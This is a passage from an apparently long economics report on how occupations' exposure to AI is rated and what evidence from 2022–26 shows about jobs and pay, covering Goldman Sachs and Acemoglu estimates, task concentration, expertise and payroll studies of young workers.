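Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had made a broader case against unaided model ratings in an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). When they changed only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20 per cent of the labels changed. When they gave each model news reports, research abstracts and facts about the occupation, changing the setting altered fewer than 1.6 per cent of labels. Where the evidence led to a different label, human and AI judges preferred the new one in over 72 per cent of cases. They argued that raters should work from outside evidence, that readers should be able to inspect the reasoning, and that researchers should redo the ratings periodically.

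Their later paper weakens the argument for giving models evidence. In it, Mouchel and colleagues set aside preference tests of this kind because they had selected the cases. They also had seven models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs with and without the evidence package. The package lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31 and made the ratings slightly worse at identifying the tasks for which people use Claude. More stable labels are not necessarily more accurate, since a rater can repeat the same mistake.

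The argument for redoing the ratings is stronger. Among tasks that the 2023 ratings marked as E1 or E2, those ratings rank a task with recorded Claude use above one without it only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The seven newer models, with instructions updated for 2026, did so between 64 and 67 per cent of the time, with or without evidence. Part of this gain could come from hindsight. Henseke and colleagues note that newer models have learned from text describing how people already use AI, so their ratings may reflect adoption rather than potential.

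### How many workers count as exposed

Mouchel and colleagues also recalculated the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, varying the credit given to tasks that need extra software or image tools. The figures are in millions.

| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings with evidence | The same, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
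| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The newer models rated more tasks as ones a general AI system could speed up by itself, and far fewer as needing software not yet built. They put between 12 and 24 per cent of tasks in the group needing new software, compared with GPT-4's 41 per cent in 2023. Exposure therefore rose between the two sets of ratings if only existing tools count, but fell if future software counts in full.

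If exposure scores are meant to describe the near future, data can help set the weight they give to software, because researchers can observe how soon firms build and adopt the tools. Mouchel and colleagues therefore go too far, for that purpose, in regarding the weight as a choice that no data can settle. Henseke and colleagues estimated which weight best fitted British workers' reports of using AI and got about a third for two of their raters, though with wide margins of error. Those reports cover 2023–24, and the weight could rise as firms install more software.

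The choice of ratings also changes which workers count as exposed. Between the 2023 ratings and the version fitted to Claude use, the exposure score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of workers in exposed occupations fell from 4.7 to 0.5 per cent in the lowest-paid fifth of the workforce and rose from 34 to 38 per cent in the highest-paid fifth. A retraining programme that used the fitted version would spend more of its money on well-paid workers. Much of the change comes from the fitting procedure, which gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings because 92 per cent of tasks have no recorded Claude use.

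### Overlap with remote and computer work

Jobs that consist of reading and writing at a screen are exposed to language models, and people can also do them from home. Across British occupations, Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between exposure and the share of full-time staff who worked mainly at home. Any change since 2022 that affected office or remote work can therefore look like an effect of AI.

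The researchers compared nine raters' exposure scores using online job adverts. At first, all nine sets of scores showed a relative fall in new adverts for exposed occupations after 2022. When they allowed remote work to have its own effect in each period, seven raters' scores showed a significant rise and two a small fall, so researchers using a single rater could have reported either result.

Exposure scores contain some information specific to AI. Among British workers in the same broad class of occupation, those around the 75th percentile of exposure were 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than those around the 25th. Allowing for workers' use of other workplace technology reduced the gap to 15 points, so about a third of it reflected digital work in general.

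### Old ratios and new scores

Exposure researchers hold each occupation's mix of tasks fixed, much as manpower planners held each industry's mix of occupations fixed. An interpreter who now spends the day correcting machine translations is still scored on the old list of tasks. This may cause little error over short periods. Between 2017 and 2023–24 the average British worker moved up 4.5 percentile points in the exposure ranking, and Henseke and colleagues attributed almost all of the rise to growth in exposed occupations. The mix of activities within occupations became no more exposed. Hollister had found the opposite for schooling in the 1960s, when most of the change came from within occupations. The British survey ended in early 2024, when only a quarter of workers reported using AI, so it cannot show whether AI has changed the tasks since then.

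The scores also treat tasks as independent, much as planners forecast output, productivity and staffing separately. Halving the time an interpreter needs to prepare a list of terms does not shorten the court hearing. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if occupations do not divide into separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". In the newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues, each model split a task into steps and based the label on the step that takes the most time. This accounts for dependence between the steps of a task, but not between tasks.

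Exposure scores go out of date faster than staffing patterns did. The 2023 scores were based on an imagined model that could read 2,000 words, while the 2026 rating instructions assume a system that browses the web and works in office software. People's use of AI is changing too. Three-quarters of Copilot users' goals fell within 20 work activities in January 2024 and within 28 by September. Researchers were still using the 2023 scores in studies of employment in 2026. BLS, which draws on those scores for its combined categories, warns that its theoretical sources assume capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

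Updating the scores costs much less than taking a census to update staffing patterns. But successive versions are hard to compare, because both the AI system being assessed and the model assessing it have usually changed. Revised lists of occupations caused a similar problem for auditors of the BLS projections. Mouchel and colleagues plan to keep every dated version and to rerate a task only when the main evidence about it changes, which should make it easier to tell real changes in exposure from those caused by a new rater.

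Defenders of the scores reply that exposure measures potential and was never meant to forecast jobs. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and their definition covers both tools that help workers and tools that replace them. This answers critics who expect exposed occupations to have shrunk by now, but doubts about the ratings remain, because a count of workers with high potential exposure still depends on the rater and the weight. The E2 label is also partly a forecast, since it assumes that someone could build software that works. Some researchers go beyond treating exposure as potential. Anthropic, for example, introduced observed exposure as "a new measure of AI displacement risk".

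Researchers can test a claim about potential with experiments, but not with employment figures. They could time people at a sample of tasks with and without AI, have others judge the quality of the results, and check whether the tasks labelled E1 take half as long with AI. Eloundou and colleagues instead validated their scores by comparing them with other ratings.

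## From exposed tasks to jobs lost

To turn an exposure score into a number of jobs, a forecaster has to estimate how many employers will adopt AI, how much time it will save them, how far their prices will fall and how much more customers will then buy. Pay may change too, and workers may take on new tasks. Economists have started from similar scores and reached very different results, mostly because they made different assumptions about these steps.

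### One occupation of 100,000

The basic calculation has three lines:

> fall in labour per unit of output = exposed share of the work × share of that work for which employers adopt AI × share of time saved
>
> fall in price = fall in labour per unit × labour's share of costs
>
> new employment = old employment × (1 − fall in labour per unit) × (1 + elasticity of demand × fall in price)

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and half of its work is exposed. Employers adopt AI for 40 per cent of the exposed work, and it halves the time that work takes. Labour per unit of output falls by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If labour makes up 60 per cent of costs and employers pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 6 per cent. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers buy 3 per cent more, which leaves 92,700 jobs, a loss of 7,300. With an elasticity of 2, they buy 12 per cent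 more, and employment rises by 800.

Employment stays level at an elasticity of about 1.85. In the earlier engineering example the break-even value was 1, because the price fell by the same proportion as labour per unit. Here 40 per cent of costs do not change, so the price falls by a smaller proportion than labour per unit.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Jobs, elasticity 0.5 | Jobs, elasticity 2 |
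|---|---|---|
| None | −7,300 | +800 |
| Adoption is 20 per cent, not 40 | −3,600 | +700 |
| Checking the AI's work takes back a quarter of the time saved | −5,400 | +800 |
| Employers pass on only half the saving | −8,700 | −4,600 |
| Workers' pay rises by 5 per cent | −8,500 | −4,100 |

If demand is elastic, halving adoption makes almost no difference to employment. Employment then depends mainly on whether the saving reaches customers, which may not happen if the software is expensive, competition is weak or the remaining workers win higher pay.

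Economists call it the Jevons paradox when cheaper work leads to more of it, after the nineteenth-century finding that using coal more efficiently raised coal consumption. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), the economist Elsie Peng uses the paradox to explain why AI that helps workers can either add or remove jobs. To separate occupations where AI helps workers from those where it replaces them, she looks at how much of the work is unstructured or needs someone on site. Interior designers and customer service representatives are both exposed to AI, but designers do more unstructured or on-site work.

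Few studies estimate the elasticity for single occupations, but Freeman's results for the 1960s offer a rough guide. If employers respond to AI lowering the cost of work as they responded to changes in pay then, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of an occupation's work will lead them to want 4 to 9 per cent more of it, and the example occupation will lose between 1,900 and 6,400 jobs. The figures are sixty years old and come from changes in pay, not technology, but they suggest that employment usually falls.

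In a June 2026 interview for Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, MIT researcher Neil Thompson said that a system able to do a task still needs the right information, such as a patient's records, and must cost less than the worker. He expects large firms to automate well before small ones, and many minor tasks to be automated much later or never.

The formula also treats pay and the list of tasks as fixed. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model in which wages, skills and moves between occupations change together, and in which AI can speed up a task, simplify it or take it over. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, found that changing a job's tasks can have large effects on earnings, which differ widely between workers. A headcount forecast would miss these effects. Employers can also change the job itself,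 so *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) separates firms that advertise a different mix of jobs from firms that change the tasks within comparable jobs.

### Goldman Sachs: from a cut-off to a historical ratio

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has published estimates of displacement since 2023. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, its economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues judged that AI could automate 13 of the 39 work activities in O*NET, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital is level 6. They assumed AI could not automate jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labour. They estimated that AI could do a quarter of American work, or between about 15 and 35 per cent under other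 assumptions.

To get from tasks to workers, the economists used cut-offs. Occupations with at least 50 per cent of their work exposed would probably lose their workers to AI, those with 10 to 49 per cent would gain a useful tool, and the rest would see no change. This put 7 per cent of American workers in the first group, 63 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. The economists wrote that they had chosen the cut-offs "for illustration". Under this rule, an occupation goes from losing nobody to losing everyone when its exposure rises from 49 to 50 per cent. The calculation leaves out prices and demand.

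The same report estimated that AI exposes the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI Could Raise Global GDP by 7 Percent* noted that not all of this exposure would lead to layoffs.

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) dropped the simple cut-off. For more than 800 occupations, it considered how repetitive the tasks were, how much harm an error would do, how closely the tasks were connected, and how valuable the exposed tasks were compared with the going wage. It forecast that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of workers, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent. It also estimated that 2.5 per cent of jobs would be at risk if firms everywhere adopted the current uses of AI and cut staff in proportion to the time saved, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of zero.

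Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) repeated the bank's figure of 6 to 7 per cent. In June, Joseph Briggs, who leads the team, put the figure at 9 per cent, or 15 million workers over ten years. He multiplied the 15 per cent productivity gain he expects from full adoption by the historical ratio of displacement to productivity gains. The Miami Herald describes this ratio as about half a percentage point of extra job destruction for every 1 per cent gain in productivity. That would give 7.5 per cent, so his 9 per cent implies a ratio of 0.6.

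The expected productivity gain was already 15 per cent in January, when Fortune (2026) reported on an earlier note by the team. The rise from 6 or 7 per cent to 9 therefore seems to come from the last step, the conversion of productivity into lost jobs, rather than from a new view of what AI can do. The historical ratio reflects how quickly firms adopted earlier technologies and how customers responded to lower prices. It will be wrong for AI if either differs this time, and it does not show which occupations will lose the jobs.

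### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much smaller

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimated AI's effect on productivity, not on jobs. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the affected tasks' share of output multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu took from Eloundou and colleagues the estimate that about 20 per cent of tasks were exposed. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of exposed tasks within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks. In early experiments AI had saved about 27 per cent of labour costs, and labour was a little over half of total costs, so each of these tasks would become about 15 per cent cheaper. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

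Goldman's 15 per cent is a gain in output per worker, so the fairest comparison counts only the labour saved.

| Step | Goldman Sachs | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 25% | 20% |
| Share of that work automated | 100% | 23% |
| Labour saved on it | 60% | 27% |
| Gain in output per worker | 15% | about 1.2% |

Goldman's economists do not publish the 60 per cent, which is 15 divided by 25. Their calculation adds up the savings from displaced workers, the faster work of those who stay and the output of those who find new jobs. Still, the table shows that the twelvefold gap comes mostly from adoption, which accounts for a factor of 4.3, and the time saved, which accounts for 2.2. The exposure estimates account for only 1.25.

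The estimates differ on adoption partly because they cover different periods. Acemoglu's covers the ten years from 2024. Goldman's ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, and the bank reported in 2025 that only 9.3 per cent of American companies had used generative AI in production in the previous two weeks. Both estimates could be right if adoption is slow for a decade and then nearly complete.

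But Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The 23 per cent probably understates how much work is worth automating, because a firm that wants a camera to inspect its products often has to pay for a system built for that one task, while the same chatbot can serve thousands of tasks. His figure for time saved comes from studies of early language-model tools, which did less of the work unaided than later systems do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones. The theorem does cover only savings on tasks people already do, so it would miss the value of a new drug or a new kind of business.

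Acemoglu is in one respect more pessimistic about jobs than Briggs. In the June 2026 interview, he expected net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. Briggs's 9 per cent includes everyone who has to change jobs, and he expects new work to absorb all of them in the long run, so he forecasts no permanent net losses. The table shows what each figure includes.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of US jobs | Period |
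|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | Workers in occupations at least half exposed | 7% | Once adoption is widespread |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | Workers displaced | 6–7% (range 3–14%) | Once adoption is widespread |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | Jobs at risk if current uses of AI spread | 2.5% | Not stated |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | Workers displaced | 9% | Ten years |
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | Net jobs lost | Less than 2–4% | Five years |

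Briggs and Acemoglu disagree mainly about new work. Briggs points out that about 85 per cent of American job growth over the past 80 years came from new positions created by technology. Employers already create around 30 million jobs a year and destroy 29 million, so creating 5 per cent more would absorb 1.5 million displaced workers a year. Acemoglu replies that no law of economics makes new jobs match lost ones. In his reading, job creation has mostly lagged behind job destruction since the late 1970s, especially for workers without degrees. Goldman's own 2023 report reproduced research by Acemoglu and a colleague that found the same thing.

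Even if Briggs is right about the total, the new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones. Evan Tylenda, another analyst at the bank, expects AI to displace office workers while demand grows for cleaners, home carers, electricians and engineers. Office workers may not want cleaning or care jobs, and they would have to retrain to become electricians or engineers.

### Many tasks or a few

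Occupations with the same exposure score may fare very differently, depending on how the exposure is spread over their tasks. For example, two occupations might each have ten equal tasks. In the first, AI does a fifth of every task. In the second, it does all of two tasks and none of the others. Both score 20 per cent, but workers in the second occupation can hand over two tasks and spend the time saved on the other eight.

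Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether this matters. They used résumés to find the employees who built each firm's AI systems, had a language model extract what the systems did, and matched these uses to the O*NET tasks of the firm's other workers. They then followed employment by firm and occupation between 2010 and 2023. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the researchers used differences in adoption that came from where firms usually recruit. When a university began producing many AI graduates, a firm that had always hired there could adopt AI more cheaply than its rivals.

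An occupation's share of a firm's jobs fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years when the average exposure of its tasks was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher. The share rose by about 7.5 per cent when exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks.

Bryan Seegmiller, one of the researchers, gives a simpler version in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026). He says demand for workers fell where AI took over most of a job's tasks and rose where it took over only some. The estimates support this only for some jobs. Where average exposure is one standard deviation above normal, the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks has to be about two standard deviations above normal to cancel the loss in demand. A job with high exposure spread over half its tasks would probably still shrink.

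Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses. Within firms, employment in the best-paid and most exposed occupations fell by about 3 per cent relative to the least exposed. After accounting for firm growth, the exposed occupations gained slightly. Food preparation workers' share of employment fell even though AI could do little of their work, because their employers rarely adopted it and grew more slowly.

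French data for 2018–20 show a similar pattern. According to Gulf Times' *What AI Means for Growth and Jobs*, firms that adopted AI increased both sales and employment, and demand rose even for accountants, telemarketers and secretaries. The article's economists think the main danger for workers is losing their jobs to firms that use AI, not to AI itself.

Growth at the first firms to adopt AI is a poor guide to what happens at full adoption. A firm that cuts its price gains customers from its rivals, so the demand it faces is much more elastic than demand for the whole industry. Once every firm has adopted AI, none of them can grow in this way, and the industry's elasticity determines how many jobs are left.

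Other studies have also found this result about concentration. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compared the text of patents with descriptions of the work in each American census occupation. Over the twentieth century, occupations whose tasks were more exposed on average grew more slowly, but among occupations with the same average exposure, those with concentrated exposure grew faster. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) examined British civil service vacancies. It found that one standard deviation more average exposure was associated with 10.4 per cent fewer advertised posts in the second year after ChatGPT's release, and uneven exposure with more posts in every year.

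Liu and colleagues also used their model to project AI's effects over the next five to ten years. They expect demand to shift towards occupations with lower pay, less schooling and more men, the reverse of the twentieth-century trend. Because they forecast shares, blue-collar work could gain share while losing jobs. The forecast also assumes that AI will mostly take over mental work that requires little experience. This assumption matters because Hampole and colleagues found that the most exposed high-paid occupations had slightly gained share up to 2023, though their data largely predate generative AI.

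### The expert part or the routine part

Concentration measures how many tasks a technology takes over, but not which ones. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that it matters whether these are the occupation's hardest tasks or its easiest. Their main example is two clerical occupations that both involved a lot of routine work in 1980.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
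|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them with harder work, such as reconciling accounts that did not match. Fewer people could do that work, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the skilled part of the job, tracking and pricing, and left counting and stocking. More people could do the remaining work, so employment rose and pay fell.

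Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They treated a task as expert if its description used rare, field-specific words. Where the remaining work became more expert, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, and where it became less expert the opposite happened. Losing tasks of any kind also reduced employment. In their account, the number of tasks affects the demand for workers, and the expertise required affects the supply.

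The model assumes that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is above one. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may instead have needed fewer accounting clerks because software made each clerk more productive and there are only so many accounts to keep. The formula predicts this when elasticity is low. The rise in the clerks' pay fits Autor and Thompson's own explanation better, but average pay would also rise if the least skilled clerks left first. Online shopping probably added to the number of inventory clerks too, though growing demand alone should have raised their pay.

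AI could help or hurt the workers in an occupation. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is a minor task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant, so the same software would help the professor and threaten the assistant's pay. The effect can also change over time. Amazon's systems first removed most of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and its robots may now remove the lifting, which would leave fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs.

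Their theory conflicts with the research on concentration in an example both groups use, an academic whose expense reports a machine takes over. Liu and colleagues think this could increase demand for academics, because they would have more time for work that matters. Thompson expects people in that position to earn more but to be fewer. The two effects may work at different speeds. Hampole and colleagues followed firms for five years, which is long enough for a firm to expand but perhaps too short for many people to enter or leave an occupation. Autor and Thompson compared years almost four decades apart.

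An exposure score based on routine tasks would have been about the same for accounting clerks and inventory clerks in 1980. A planner who used it to cut training for both would have been right about accounting clerks but wrong about inventory clerks, whose number nearly tripled. That mistake would have done little harm, because by then inventory clerks needed hardly any training.

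## What happened to jobs in exposed occupations, 2022–26

Economists usually rank occupations by their exposure to AI and ask whether the exposed ones did worse after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few studies have found that exposed occupations as a whole lost many workers, but several have found that fewer young people were getting jobs in them. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, mainly because exposed occupations had begun to fall behind before ChatGPT.

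Overall job shares have barely changed. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares the most and least exposed quarters of American occupations. The most exposed had 24.1 per cent of jobs on average between January 2018 and October 2022, and 24.5 per cent between then and June 2026. The least exposed slipped from 25.9 to 24.9 per cent. Hourly pay rose about 3.5 per cent more in the most exposed group. However, the share of workers under 30 fell from 19 to 18 per cent in that group, while it stayed at about 33 per cent in the least exposed.

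### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known estimate of job losses comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and tracked employment by age.

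Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap is a fall in jobs, and the rest is growth that did not happen. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same two exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

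Earlier versions gave a headline figure of 13 per cent with data to July 2025 and 16 per cent with data to September 2025, after removing shocks to whole firms. The August 2026 version uses the simpler comparison above, which would have given 15 per cent for July 2025. On that measure, the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent in eleven months.

An 11 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 hardly affects an occupation's total, because they make up less than a tenth of the sample. If 8,000 of an occupation's 100,000 workers are that young, it loses 880 jobs, less than 1 per cent of the total. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. An audit that counts only workers per occupation, as the audits of the BLS projections do, would probably miss the loss among young workers.

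The young workers' losses came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Since 2022 both hiring and separations have fallen across the American labour market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell behind in the former. Most of those who lost out were looking for a first job. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California's unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

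Anthropic's economists found a similar fall in hiring in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 per cent who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in the exposed group has averaged 14 per cent below its 2022 level, relative to the unexposed group. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such fall. According to TechInformed, Anthropic later corrected the chart of this result, which had the two groups' labels reversed.

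National surveys show a smaller loss than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP payroll sample, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, where the gap is over 20 points in both, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, so if young workers moved to small or new ones, it would show a loss that did not occur nationally.

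Other studies are split in the same way. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes one by Tucker, which found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell straight after ChatGPT's release, though part of the fall may have started earlier. Another, by Johnston and Makridis, found that exposure was associated with rising employment across sectors up to 2024. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found almost no relation between an industry's exposure and its job gains and losses, either before ChatGPT or since. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites two more studies that found no distinct decline in junior hiring or rise in unemployment.

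### How an existing trend can pass for an effect of AI

Suppose an occupation has grown 2 percentage points a year more slowly than others since 2012 because of older office software. Between 2022 and 2025 it will fall about 6 per cent behind. If it also scores high on AI exposure, a researcher whose data begin in 2022 may attribute the whole loss to AI. The researcher should instead compare the rate after 2022 with the rate before. If the occupation still falls behind by 2 points a year, AI has had no visible effect, and if it falls behind by 3, AI may have added 1.

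This mistake is easy to make with exposure scores because they are highest for office work, which computers had been changing for decades. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, tested for it using data back to 2012 on 323 groups of white-collar occupations. Gan separates producing a first version of something, such as drafting a report, writing code or entering data, from judging whether it is right. A language model scored where each of the 19,265 O*NET tasks falls between the two. On a random sample of 200 tasks, its scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human raters' scores.

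Employment grew more slowly in occupations with more first-draft work in every period Gan examined. The table shows how much slower growth was, in per cent a year, for an occupation that scored 10 percentage points higher. The estimates in each row control for the other score and for how routine the work is.

| | 2012–16 | 2016–19 | 2019–22 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-draft work | −1.05 | −1.25 | −1.00 | −1.16 |
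| Exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues | −0.45 | −0.72 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

Occupations with more first-draft work grew more slowly than others, by about the same margin before ChatGPT as after it. Language models cannot have caused the slower growth in 2012–16 or 2016–19, so a study of 2022–25 alone would have attributed to AI an employment gap that had been widening for a decade.

The result is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect at all. Gan's test could detect only a change of about 0.9 points a year or more on the table's scale, which would nearly double the usual gap. The second row also gives some support to the view that AI has had an effect. After Gan allowed for a change in how BLS makes its estimates, the gap for exposed occupations was significantly wider in 2022–25 than in 2019–22. But it was not significantly wider than in 2016–19, and the pandemic makes 2019–22 a poor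 baseline.

Most of the pattern also comes from differences between broad families of occupations. Office support grew slowly while management, health and education grew quickly, partly because of ageing, regulation and older software. When Gan compared only occupations within the same family, the estimated effect of first-draft work over 2019–25 shrank by four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Gan also compared the same occupation across industries and found little evidence that it shrank faster in industries where firms adopted AI early.

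Unemployment records also point to an early start. In *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated Before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation and state. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a risk 20 to 80 per cent lower than other workers. The study found that their risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. It also examined the LinkedIn profiles of recent graduates, more than 10 million according to Nemecek's summary. Those who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and took longer to find them.

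Pay in Britain followed a similar pattern. Henseke and colleagues tracked about 280,000 employees from 2017 to early 2026. After 2022, pay in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI fell by about 2 per cent relative to pay in one at the 25th percentile. But the pay advantage of exposed occupations had begun to shrink before ChatGPT was released.

In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020, returned to that level by November 2022, and fell another 17 points by June 2026. The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, averaging roughly 5 points a year both before and after.

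They answer that the first part of the fall undid a pandemic boom, and that the fall should have stopped once the boom was over. Instead, it continued for more than three years. This is a good reason to look for another cause, but AI is only one candidate.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring, taxes and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates lead firms to cut hiring, which hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, a change in American tax law stopped firms deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. All three would have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI.

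Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms present in the data since 2018.

| What the estimate allows for | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
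| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have low exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture what the 2022 increases did to software firms. To test whether the tax change or over-hiring in technology explained the gap, the economists left out technology firms, and then all computer occupations. The gap hardly changed, so neither can be the main cause across exposed jobs as a whole.

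Remote work, which overlaps heavily with AI exposure, is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online career profiles and job adverts and found that most of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring disappeared once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found an effect of AI. They suspect the different data explain the different results. Neither study's data cover all employers, so the disagreement is unresolved.

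Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer significant. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Education is not the whole explanation, though, because among occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

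The strongest evidence in the payroll data that AI affected jobs comes from differences in how people use it. In occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of such use, but it did not fall where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this difference. But the tasks that people can hand over to Claude may be those that firms were already automating with older software or sending abroad.

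Hiring has been weak generally, which makes all these estimates uncertain. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the OECD and the European Central Bank attribute most of young people's difficulties in the job market to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch. It also cites conflicting American figures for 2026. Entry-level job adverts in May were down 7.5 per cent on the previous year, but employers surveyed in spring planned to hire 5.6 per cent more new graduates.

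### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing employers that hire the same kind of worker but differ in whether they adopted AI. Interest rates and business conditions should then affect both groups alike.

In late 2024 Denmark's statistics office surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT's release. After the release, their earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. FlowingData (2025) reported that the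 paper's 2025 version had ruled out effects above 1 per cent.

Young people's employment in several of these occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. The early-career share of employment, about 8 per cent, had dropped by roughly 0.6 percentage points by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that adoption by employers can account for at most 0.14 points of that drop, or under a quarter.

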